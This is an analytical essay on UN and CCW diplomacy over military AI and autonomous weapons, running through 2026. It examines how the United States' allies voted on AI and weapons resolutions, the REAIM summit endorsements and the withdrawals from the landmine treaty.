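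The complaint about vagueness would be more convincing if China had backed stricter rules elsewhere. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but to count as unacceptable a weapon had to be lethal, act without any human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone that hunts tanks by itself would not be banned if its operator could call it back. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China would give up very little.

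China's preference for the UN does not fully explain its refusals either. Like the other nuclear-armed states, China withheld its support from the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, even though the resolution came from the universal forum it favours and Xi had already agreed to the Lima statement. China seems to support the UN most readily on development, and to guard its military freedom about as closely as the other great powers do.

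### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, so the United States did not block them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the panel writes an annual report on existing research. It does not carry out inspections.

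The United States objected to the panel's members in February 2026, insisted on a recorded vote and lost by a wide margin. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the objection that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Guterres defended the panel as a way for all governments to take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", the Associated Press reported.

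The experts had three months to produce their first, preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They presented it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Group of 77 welcomed their finding that computing power, data and expertise remain highly concentrated. Developing countries had said this for years, and they could now cite a scientific body that the Assembly had appointed.

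Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and published an 18-page summary in September. They saw governments moving closer together on several points, including that poorer countries need the capacity to use and govern AI as well as access to it (UN Innovation Network, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The summary contains the chairs' own conclusions, so it does not commit any government.

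Human rights divided the participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights, but Türkiye and Japan did not, and neither did the Group of 77 and China, even though Uruguay delivered that bloc's statement as well as its own. "Digital sovereignty" may protect a small country from pressure by foreign suppliers, but it can also protect a government that uses AI to watch its critics.

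The scholars expect commitments to be most likely on access to technology. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are expected to seek common understandings on a few priorities.

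### A framework within a year

Guterres went much further on 23 November 2026, when he asked governments for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can oversee a company or a government, so countries would have to create a new body or give an existing one new powers.

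A year is very little time to set up an oversight body, though it is enough to write a declaration. Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both come to support it. An AI body would need money, technical staff and access to companies, most of which are in the United States and China. Trump had rejected international control of AI two months before Guterres spoke. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so most of the work will fall to his successor.

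### Why supporters of the UN bodies opposed a text about them

In the same week, the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution about the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 in Russian accounts). Russia wanted governments to review the two bodies' first year. Its draft also called for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency.

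Many of the countries that voted against it support both bodies. EconoTimes summarises their reasons from the UN's press release on the meeting:

- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks on its substance had begun.
- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
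- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

Procedure matters because the Assembly had set up both bodies by consensus and left the chairs to summarise the Dialogue. If governments negotiate what the Dialogue concluded, a majority can choose the conclusions it likes. During the talks, critics accused Russia of quoting the chairs' summary selectively and creating parallel negotiations. They also thought the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. Chumakov, the Russian diplomat, said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages and that some opponents did not want the text to prioritise helping developing countries.

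That explanation doesn't fit the previous year's record. In November 2025 only the United States and Argentina voted against the committee's resolution on information technology for development, according to the voting list of the United Nations (2025), so other Western governments had accepted a UN text on digital development. The Russian draft differed in its sponsor and its treatment of the new bodies, and either difference could have lost it votes. European governments probably trusted Russia's intentions less because of its war in Ukraine.

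Developing countries did not unite behind the draft either. More than 50 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for it. Zambia, which had signed the WAICO agreement, abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates of both bodies. The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December.

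### Whether rivals use the UN to slow American AI

The charge that China and Russia use the UN to hold back American AI has some support. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from China's July 2026 conference on AI governance, urges leading AI companies, most of which are American, to develop their models "with prudence". It also asks governments to keep AI supply chains stable and to consider international trade rules for AI. Such rules could make it harder for the United States to justify its chip controls. In 2024 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the adoption of China's AI resolution to attack planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

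Open-source software is another area where a principled position also brings commercial advantage. Chinese companies offer many of the best models that anyone can download, so a UN text that encourages governments to use open models might help them win business from American companies that sell access to closed ones. The American complaint that Russia's draft favoured particular technologies was reasonable on this point, even though open models also give poorer countries cheaper AI and more control over it.

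These examples suggest that China mainly wants to speed up its own AI industry and weaken American restrictions on that industry. They are poor evidence of a plan to slow American companies. The Russian draft would not give the panel or the Dialogue any power over how a company trains a model. The United States was also the first to bring AI to the Assembly, and more than 120 other countries backed its March 2024 resolution, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

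Guterres's framework could place a real burden on American developers if it led to mandatory tests or limits. But the American allies that backed the Nordic appeal in September want some of the same things, and they are very unlikely to be trying to help China win. Independent oversight would also have to cover Chinese developers. China has asked the UN to coordinate AI governance and help poorer countries, but it has not offered to let outside inspectors into its AI companies.

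## Whether allies follow Washington when AI resolutions come to a vote

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons, and the United States voted against all three. By the usual count the American nuclear umbrella covers 34 states: Japan, South Korea, Australia and the other 31 members of NATO. The table combines their votes with the lists of states that voted against the resolutions in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

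| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Against, besides the US | The 34 states under the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia | None voted against or abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia | Poland and Türkiye abstained |
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia | Britain and France voted against; the 29 other NATO members, Japan and South Korea abstained; Australia voted in favour |

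The military AI resolution mainly arranged a discussion, which took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The second resolution called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The third demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. These systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces.

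American allies did not side with Washington on individual paragraphs of the military AI resolution either. The Assembly voted separately on 14 paragraphs, and none drew more than 12 votes against and abstentions combined, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Some allies helped to write the resolutions. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the one on military AI, and Belgium and the Philippines, both US treaty allies, were among the 21 original sponsors of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

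The governments whose votes most closely matched Washington's were mostly not its treaty allies. Israel voted with the United States all three times, but it has no American treaty guarantee and has its own nuclear weapons and advanced drone industry to protect. Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is a political ally of Trump, abstained twice and opposed the nuclear text. Russia and North Korea also voted as the United States did each time, which American influence cannot plausibly explain. Two states can cast the same vote for unrelated reasons, as the United States and the European Union did in November 2026 when both objected to Russia's draft on AI governance.

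### When Washington changed its vote

How allies vote when the United States changes its position is a better test of its influence. The United States supported the earlier versions of the first two resolutions. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the military AI text by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and the autonomous weapons text by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia and North Korea opposed both, and Belarus opposed the autonomous weapons text. A year later the Trump administration, which rejects any UN authority over AI, voted against both new texts.

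No US ally followed Washington in 2025 by switching from yes to an abstention or a no on military AI. On autonomous weapons, the number of abstentions fell from 15 to 7. Türkiye was one of the seven, but it had also abstained in 2023, when the United States voted in favour.

At most one ally, Poland, shifted its position along with the United States. Poland borders Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad and has left the landmine treaty, so it had its own reasons to be wary of new limits on weapons. Neither Poland nor Türkiye gave a separate explanation of its vote.

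In 2026, the sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolution strengthened its text by asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The First Committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The committee's 2025 vote is a fairer comparison than the full Assembly's, where more delegations tend to vote. That committee vote was 156–5–8, so support grew by seven votes while the wording became stronger and the United States remained opposed.

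(Published counts vary a little. For the committee's 2025 vote on military AI, Reaching Critical Will gives 163 in favour and Klare gives 166. Both give five against and five abstaining, so the difference does not affect the comparison.)

The United States has also become isolated on subjects unrelated to AI. On the same day in October 2026, the committee voted on a resolution against the illicit trade in small arms, which it had adopted without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. Japan was one of the three sponsors. The resolution passed 178–1–0, with only the United States against, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no when the Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel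 on AI in February 2026. Allies that support military AI resolutions despite US opposition are therefore probably not making a special statement about AI.

### Whether the nuclear umbrella explains the third vote

The nuclear command resolution divided states very differently. Sorting the 171 votes by how each state relies on nuclear weapons gives this result:

| Group | For | Against | Abstaining |
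|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states (9) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Other states under the American umbrella (32) | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| All other states that voted (130) | 117 | 3 | 10 |

Ninety per cent of the states with neither nuclear weapons nor an American nuclear umbrella voted in favour, compared with 3 per cent of those with the umbrella but no nuclear weapons. The gap is too large to be chance, but the votes are weaker evidence than 32 separate decisions would be, because NATO members consult each other on nuclear policy. The identical votes of 29 members may be closer to one decision than to 29.

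The Indian research institute ORF instead sees this vote as split between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. That explains why China, India and Pakistan abstained although they have no American guarantee, but not why 31 allies without nuclear weapons also abstained. A better, broader explanation is that governments that rely on nuclear weapons for their security, whether their own or an ally's, did not want the Assembly to make demands about how those weapons work.

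On that account, the allies were protecting their own interest rather than following Washington. Their votes support this. A government that only wanted to please the United States could have voted no, but of the 34 only Britain and France did, and both have their own nuclear arsenals. All three Western nuclear powers had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably did not object to the principle.

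Governments' statements about their votes give the umbrella explanation some further support. In the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan praised Mexico's work on the draft and said it had abstained because AI's opportunities and risks need to be balanced. Switzerland had nearly the same reservation. Its delegate said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and objected to a paragraph that seemed to confuse ordinary computer failures with dangers specific to AI. Yet Switzerland, which has no nuclear protector, voted in favour. Japan did not mention deterrence, but a government that depends on American nuclear weapons has good reason to avoid discussing them in public if it can explain its vote another way.

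Egypt voted yes, but its delegate regretted that Mexico had dropped much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back". Mexico's concessions may be why most allies abstained on this resolution instead of opposing it. By contrast, Japan voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty would make it unlawful for any country that joined to rely on the US nuclear umbrella.

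Allies under the US nuclear umbrella do not always vote with Washington on nuclear resolutions. In autumn 2025 the UN First Committee voted 172 to 1, with four abstentions, for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans all nuclear tests. The United States cast the only vote against, so nearly all its allies must have voted in favour. Australia was a main sponsor, and the American delegate told the committee that the vote "in no way reflects on our steadfast commitment to our Australian allies".

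A test ban does not affect whether the United States could use its existing weapons to defend an ally, but a rule about command systems might. But Britain and France also support the test ban, and they opposed the AI resolution. Allies may abstain when a text affects how the American deterrent works or when the three Western nuclear powers agree with each other, and these votes fit both explanations equally well.

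Australia is the exception. It relies on American nuclear weapons but voted for the AI resolution, and it explained its vote to the committee separately. It has also moved away from other allies on the nuclear ban treaty. In 2022, after a change of government, it abstained on the General Assembly's annual resolution on that treaty, having previously voted against it. Domestic politics can evidently outweigh any influence that US nuclear protection has on an ally's vote.

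### How much a yes vote commits a government to

An ally risks little by voting for a recommendation that the United States dislikes. The sponsors also adjust a draft until most governments can accept it, which makes the majority larger and the text weaker. The number of states that support rules on autonomous weapons shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific:

| States | What they supported |
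|---|---|
| 163 | The First Committee's 2026 resolution, which asks for negotiations on an instrument but does not say that it must be binding |
| 130 | A binding instrument, by the campaigners' worldwide count |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one, in the campaigners' count at the CCW conference of November 2026 |
| More than 70 | The text drafted by the CCW's experts, as a basis for negotiations, by September 2026 |

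Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, takes the figure of 130 treaty supporters from Stop Killer Robots, so at least 33 of the 163 governments that voted yes were not on the campaign's list. The 98 is lower partly because only 128 states belong to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist says the count includes states that were only open to negotiating, which is the safer wording. The last figure, up from 42 a year earlier, comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

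The effect of an alliance is also hard to separate from other causes in voting records. In 2021 the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf analysed support for a ban on "killer robots" as an anticipatory response to military innovation. A government that expects to build good autonomous weapons gives up more by banning them, so its prospects could affect its position. But many states with advanced arms industries are also American allies, so the two influences overlap.

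General Assembly votes provide little evidence of whether allies are following Washington or their own interests, because 93 per cent of the states that voted on autonomous weapons in 2025 voted the same way. The evidence from the other votes is mixed. The United States, Russia and Israel have a lot to lose from a ban and voted against the text, but South Korea, which also builds increasingly autonomous weapons, did not oppose it.

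Allies have been more cautious when their position could start treaty negotiations. The Future of Life Institute reported that Australia and South Korea joined the United States, Russia and Israel in refusing to support such negotiations at a CCW meeting in 2018. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking treaty talks at the CCW's 2021 review conference, where members set the programme for the next five years. Fortune (2021) also listed Britain among the opponents of binding restrictions, and quoted the American representative calling the resulting agreement to keep talking "a dream mandate". Australia, South Korea and Britain did not oppose the Assembly's autonomous weapons text in 2025 or 2026. Their policies may have changed, but they could also support talks on an "instrument" without accepting that it should be binding.

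### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The next CCW review conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, was a harder test than the Assembly votes because any member could block a decision. It began with more agreement than the 2021 meeting. Under a Dutch chair, a group of government experts had spent three years drafting elements of an agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, its chair later told the United Nations. The American and Russian delegations had therefore let the text through. (AFP's account, in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates the agreement to the Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it.)

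The dispute in Geneva was over what should happen to that text. Guterres asked in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference's decision borrowed from several positions:

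| Proposal | Time allowed | What the talks would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Belgium | One year | A draft protocol, which would bind states that accepted it |
| Elmer Schialer, the committee's chair | Two years | A draft protocol |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |
| Final decision | Two years | An "instrument" whose legal force members will decide later |

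Treaty supporters got Schialer's timetable, which was much closer to theirs than to the American one, but they lost the commitment to a protocol. The experts will recommend whether the rules they draft should be binding, but no government has to accept the recommendation.

#### Belgium and the larger European allies

Belgium was the only NATO member in the group of seven, which also included Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In October the Belgian delegation had warned the First Committee that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. Belgium hosts NATO's headquarters and, according to many published accounts, American nuclear bombs, yet it openly campaigned for a treaty that Washington opposed. It abstained on the resolution on AI in nuclear command, as did every other NATO member without nuclear weapons of its own. Belgium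 is the clearest case of an ally that departs from Washington on conventional weapons but stays close to it on nuclear ones.

Britain, France and Germany were more cautious. In 2017 France and Germany had proposed a political declaration on autonomous weapons instead of a treaty. By 2022 they and five other European governments supported outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. Britain opposed binding rules in 2021. None of the three voted against the Assembly's 2026 resolution, but they did not join the seven countries that pressed for a protocol within a year.

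Their voters appear to want more. In a poll that Løvold cites, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, and support in France and Germany was similarly strong. The poll may overstate support, because the Future of Life Institute, which published it with the survey company Dynata, campaigns for such a treaty, and a general question about controlling AI weapons is easy to agree with. Even so, fear of voters probably did not hold these governments back.

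All three have large arms industries and armed forces that expect to fight beside American ones, and Britain and France also have global military roles. Belgium has smaller forces and less to lose from a ban. All four have the same treaty guarantee, so the difference between Belgium and its larger allies could reflect military ambition more than closeness to Washington.

#### Who weakened the outcome

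Press reports disagree about who was responsible for the weaker agreement. The summary of Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to Russian opposition, while CNA's article of the same title (2026) blames big arms producers "like the US and Russia". Jurist also names both countries.

The second version is more accurate. The United States had asked for a non-binding result, and either its objection or Russia's would have been enough to block a treaty mandate. The two countries differed more in their methods, as the American delegation offered an alternative, though a slow one, while Russia raised procedural objections.

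Russia had used procedure to obstruct the CCW before. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, so the delegates had to meet informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Such tactics can use up much of a short conference, and they let other opponents of a treaty avoid attention. A government that doubts the value of a treaty does not have to say so while Russia and the United States are blocking one, so it is difficult to judge how many American allies were privately relieved by the result.

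The accounts also differ on when the conference ended and what it decided, mainly because they were published at different times. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) came out on the afternoon of Friday 20 November, before the final negotiations. Delegates talked through the night and reached agreement early on Saturday, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

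Opinions of the agreement varied even more. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty, Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing, and Deen called it a dead end in a headline. The experts now have a deadline and instructions to draft an instrument, neither of which the 2021 conference gave them, so "dead end" goes too far. Whether the agreement is a significant step forward depends on what governments do with the draft.

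When the drafting ends in 2028, the CCW's members will again need consensus to adopt a binding protocol, and either Washington or Moscow could block it. If one did, Belgium and the other supporters of a treaty would have to settle for a weaker text or take the draft to another forum, as Canada did with landmines. A treaty agreed elsewhere would require any ally that joined to change what its forces may buy and use, which none of the Assembly's resolutions has required.

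## Whether doubt about American protection makes states less willing to limit military AI

A government that doubts American forces would come to its defense has more reason to keep its own weapons, and so more reason to resist limits on military AI. But doubt can also have the opposite effect. Allies avoid quarrels with Washington partly because they want its protection, and an ally that expects less protection has less to lose by signing a text that Washington dislikes.

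### When doubt should make restraint harder

Let p be an ally's own estimate of the chance that the United States would defend it. Let N be the harm a limit would do if the ally had to fight without American help. Let D be the harm if Washington punished the ally for signing, for example by moving a brigade elsewhere. That punishment matters only as far as the ally expected protection in the first place, so the cost of accepting the limit is

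(1 − p) × N + p × D.

As p falls, the ally worries more about N and less about D. Doubt therefore makes the limit more costly when N is larger than D, and less costly when D is larger. If Washington has no objection to the limit, D is zero and doubt can only make the limit harder to accept. Some invented figures show the two cases:

| Ally | N | D | Cost when p = 0.9 | Cost when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
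| Close to Russia | 10 | 4 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Far from Russia | 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Distance matters because Estonia could lose territory in the first days of a war, while Portugal would probably have months to prepare. But D is also high for exposed countries, which value American protection most. The Baltic Assembly (2024), a joint body of the three Baltic parliaments, stressed the "need for a permanent US presence" in the region. A Baltic government may want more weapons of its own and take unusual care not to annoy Washington. Both would make it slow to sign a text that the United States opposes.

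A large arms industry can make a state either less or more willing to limit military AI. A country that builds drones loses sales and experience under a limit, whatever the United States does. But it also depends less on American equipment, so it can more easily ignore American objections. Doubt about American protection should therefore reduce willingness most in the Baltic states and little in France, which is far from Russia and has its own nuclear weapons and arms makers.

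However, Snyder's work on alliances suggests that an ally that fears abandonment may cling to its protector. The Pentagon has promised to favour "model allies", so an ally that doubts American protection may think a quarrel with Washington would be more dangerous than before. If D doubled from 4 to 8 as p fell, the distant ally's cost would rise from 3.8 to 5.6. Doubt makes an ally more independent only if the ally believes its own behaviour no longer affects what Washington will do.

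### What the delegates at A Coruña described

The evidence people cite most often is the February 2026 REAIM summit. Support was clearly lower than in Seoul, though the gap narrowed after the meeting.

| Summit | States attending | Endorsed at the close | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 60 | 63 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 | 45 |

The figures for the close of the Seoul summit come from The Japan Times (2024). Two days later, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), put the number of endorsers at 61. For A Coruña, RSIS counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry later listed 45. The difference between the summits shrank from 25 states to 18, so more than a quarter of the apparent fall was due to late endorsements.

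The delegates who spoke to Reuters blamed uncertainty about how transatlantic ties would look "in coming months and years". Horowitz and Kahn point out that the great powers might oppose the principles. Ariga notes that a text endorsed now could later clash with a country's changing relationship with the United States or China.

These accounts describe governments afraid of being out of step with a great power. They fit Snyder's clinging ally better than an ally that wants more weapons because it expects to fight alone. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, did make an argument about weapons when he spoke of a prisoner's dilemma, but it concerned how fast Russia and China were moving, and he did not mention American protection. He also thought their speed made work on responsible use more urgent.

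The delegates' testimony is weak evidence. Reuters did not name them, and Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) notes that no state had officially explained why it did or did not endorse the text.

### A more detailed text with few obligations

*Artificial Urgency* puts more weight on the wording, which it considers more prescriptive than the Seoul text. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, also told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The two documents, published by The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) and REAIM (2026), differ as follows:

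| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Keep working to make AI more traceable | Maintain audit trails throughout a system's life, with incident reporting |
| Risk | Discuss testing, monitoring and oversight | Consider assessing the risks before deployment, and update the assessments |
| Responsible official | Nothing specific | Encourage departments to name one, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
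| Trust between states | Encourage confidence-building measures | Share policies, explore visits and consider crisis communications |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to a decision to use them | Nothing |

The A Coruña text gives defence ministries more to do, but mostly uses verbs such as "consider" and "encourage". States share information only "where consistent with national security". The text also leaves out the most demanding ideas. RSIS found that it reflects only two of the five core recommendations from the summits' own expert commission and omits a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons.

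A government that expected to need autonomous weapons could endorse all of this and still buy them. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said at the summit that the rule that a human must always trigger a weapon was already outdated, yet the Netherlands endorsed the text. Paperwork may have put some governments off, but the fear of losing a useful weapon is a poor explanation for refusing to sign.

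### Why states without American protection also stayed away

Many states outside the American alliances had practical reasons for not signing. UNIDIR consulted governments in five regions before the summit, and UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) gives their reasons for not endorsing the earlier texts:

- Many preferred to negotiate at the UN, particularly when they had too few diplomats to follow several forums.
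- Some needed clearance from several ministries, and a few had seen the Seoul text only at the summit itself.
- Some had no national policy on military AI, or no ministry in charge of it.
- Several Latin American governments feared that the clause on nuclear weapons would make those weapons seem legitimate.
- Some regarded the process as led by Western countries.

The A Coruña text had no nuclear clause, so objections to one cannot explain its lower support, though the other objections still applied. The host had also postponed the summit from late 2025, and RSIS thinks the process lost momentum because of the delay. RSIS rejects the idea that the UN's work on military AI drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored that work. But a foreign ministry with only one official covering military AI may still sensibly choose the forum where every country has a vote.

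The numbers also limit how much of the fall could come from allies' doubts. Even if the United States and all 34 states under its nuclear umbrella endorsed the Seoul text, at least 28 of the 63 endorsers were other countries. Only 18 countries outside the umbrella are on the A Coruña list, so at least ten of the 18 lost endorsements came from such states, although some of them have looser security ties with Washington.

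American absence could have discouraged these states in simpler ways than by making them doubt American protection. China had also refused the Seoul text, which 60 countries endorsed anyway, so the new factor in 2026 was the absence of the United States. A text that neither leading AI power accepts covers fewer of the military forces that other countries fear. American diplomats had also spent months collecting support for their own declaration in 2023, whereas Washington sent a much smaller delegation to Spain than it had to Seoul. Support can fall because no government with comparable resources is asking for it.

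### Which allies endorsed the text

The Spanish list includes 27 of the 34 states under the umbrella, or 79 per cent. The other 18 endorsers make up no more than 36 per cent of the remaining countries at the summit, excluding the United States. Allies were thus much more likely than other countries to endorse a text that Washington had declined.

Some of the states that endorsed the summit text had unusually good reasons to doubt American protection. They included Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, all of which Trump was still threatening with tariffs over Greenland two weeks before the summit. Canada, which Trump had repeatedly said should become an American state, also endorsed the text. So did Japan and South Korea, which are near China and rely on American forces, and Ukraine, which was at war and had no American guarantee.

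These endorsements count against the view that doubt generally makes states refuse common rules. One would also expect them if doubt had made some governments less deferential to Washington. But most of these countries had supported REAIM when their relations with the United States were good, so they may have just continued their existing policy. Ukraine also depends on European arms and money, and it gave up little by endorsing a modest text alongside its European supporters.

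Seven allies are missing from the A Coruña list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. At least five had joined the US declaration by November 2023, so those five were not opposed to principles of this kind. None of the seven voted against the UN resolution on military AI in December 2025 or abstained on it, although the United States opposed it. If they stayed out of the A Coruña text to please Washington, it is hard to see why they did not side with the United States at the UN two months earlier. They may just have been slow to join, since the list grew for months after the summit.

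Even so, four of the seven border Russia, counting its territory of Kaliningrad. Among NATO's European members, only six do:

| NATO member bordering Russia | A Coruña text | Landmine treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Endorsed | Still a member |
| Finland | Endorsed | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Not on the list | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Poland | Not on the list | Left on 20 February 2026 |

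Four of the six border states are missing, compared with three of the other 25 NATO allies. If the seven absences were distributed at random, the chance of at least four being border states would be about 1.4 per cent. That calculation overstates the evidence, because the Baltic governments coordinate their defence policies and the border is only one of many ways to group the allies. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if exposed countries were more reluctant to accept rules.

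### Why five allies left the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty is a better test of whether states that fear for their security want back the weapons they gave up, because it actually bans a weapon. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that governments had to consider every measure to strengthen deterrence, Baltic Sentinel reported. Two weeks later, Finland's government decided to leave too. The policy change led Lithuania to plan to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

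Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the withdrawals an unnecessary risk to civilians. The mine-clearance charity MAG accepted that Russia's neighbours had "legitimate fears", but urged them to keep observing the treaty's norms after leaving it.

The ministers blamed Russia and did not publicly blame the United States. Their silence is weak evidence that they trusted American protection, since governments that want American troops to stay have good reason not to call the United States unreliable. The timing is consistent with either fear of Russia or doubt about the United States. The statement came in the same month that Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, but Lithuania's parliament had already voted in July 2024, while Biden was president, to leave the separate treaty on cluster munitions. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit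 Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his government was also considering leaving the cluster munitions treaty.

The dates when these countries joined the landmine treaty give mixed support to the idea that protection makes restraint easier. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004 and Latvia in 2005 (ICDS, 2026). All three entered NATO in 2004, which fits the idea. But Finland gave up mines in 2012, when it had no American guarantee and a long border with Russia, and took them back less than three years after joining NATO. It had gained protection, but the threat from Russia had grown.

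Russia's conduct therefore explains the withdrawals better than doubt about Washington, though Polish or Lithuanian ministers could have considered both. Finland's different choices on mines and AI also show that a government may reject a rule that bans a weapon it wants and still accept one that makes its procedures more careful.

### What allies are buying

Governments that endorsed the A Coruña text are also buying large quantities of drones and military AI. The sums below cover different periods and kinds of equipment, so they do not show which government is buying the most.

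| Government | Plan | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Drones of all kinds over several years, announced in October 2025 | €10 billion |
| France | Drones, under its military spending law for 2024–30 | €5 billion |
| Britain | Autonomous systems during the current parliament, announced in June 2025 | More than £4 billion |
| Ukraine | About 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 | More than 110 billion hryvnias (about $2.6 billion) |
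| Japan | Uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles to defend its coast, in the fiscal 2026 budget | ¥100 billion (about $640 million) |
| South Korea | About 11,000 training drones in 2026, for a plan to teach 500,000 soldiers to fly them | 20.5 billion won (about $15 million) |

These plans alone are weak evidence of doubt about American protection. The French law dates from 2023, and armies that trust the United States completely have also learned from the war in Ukraine.

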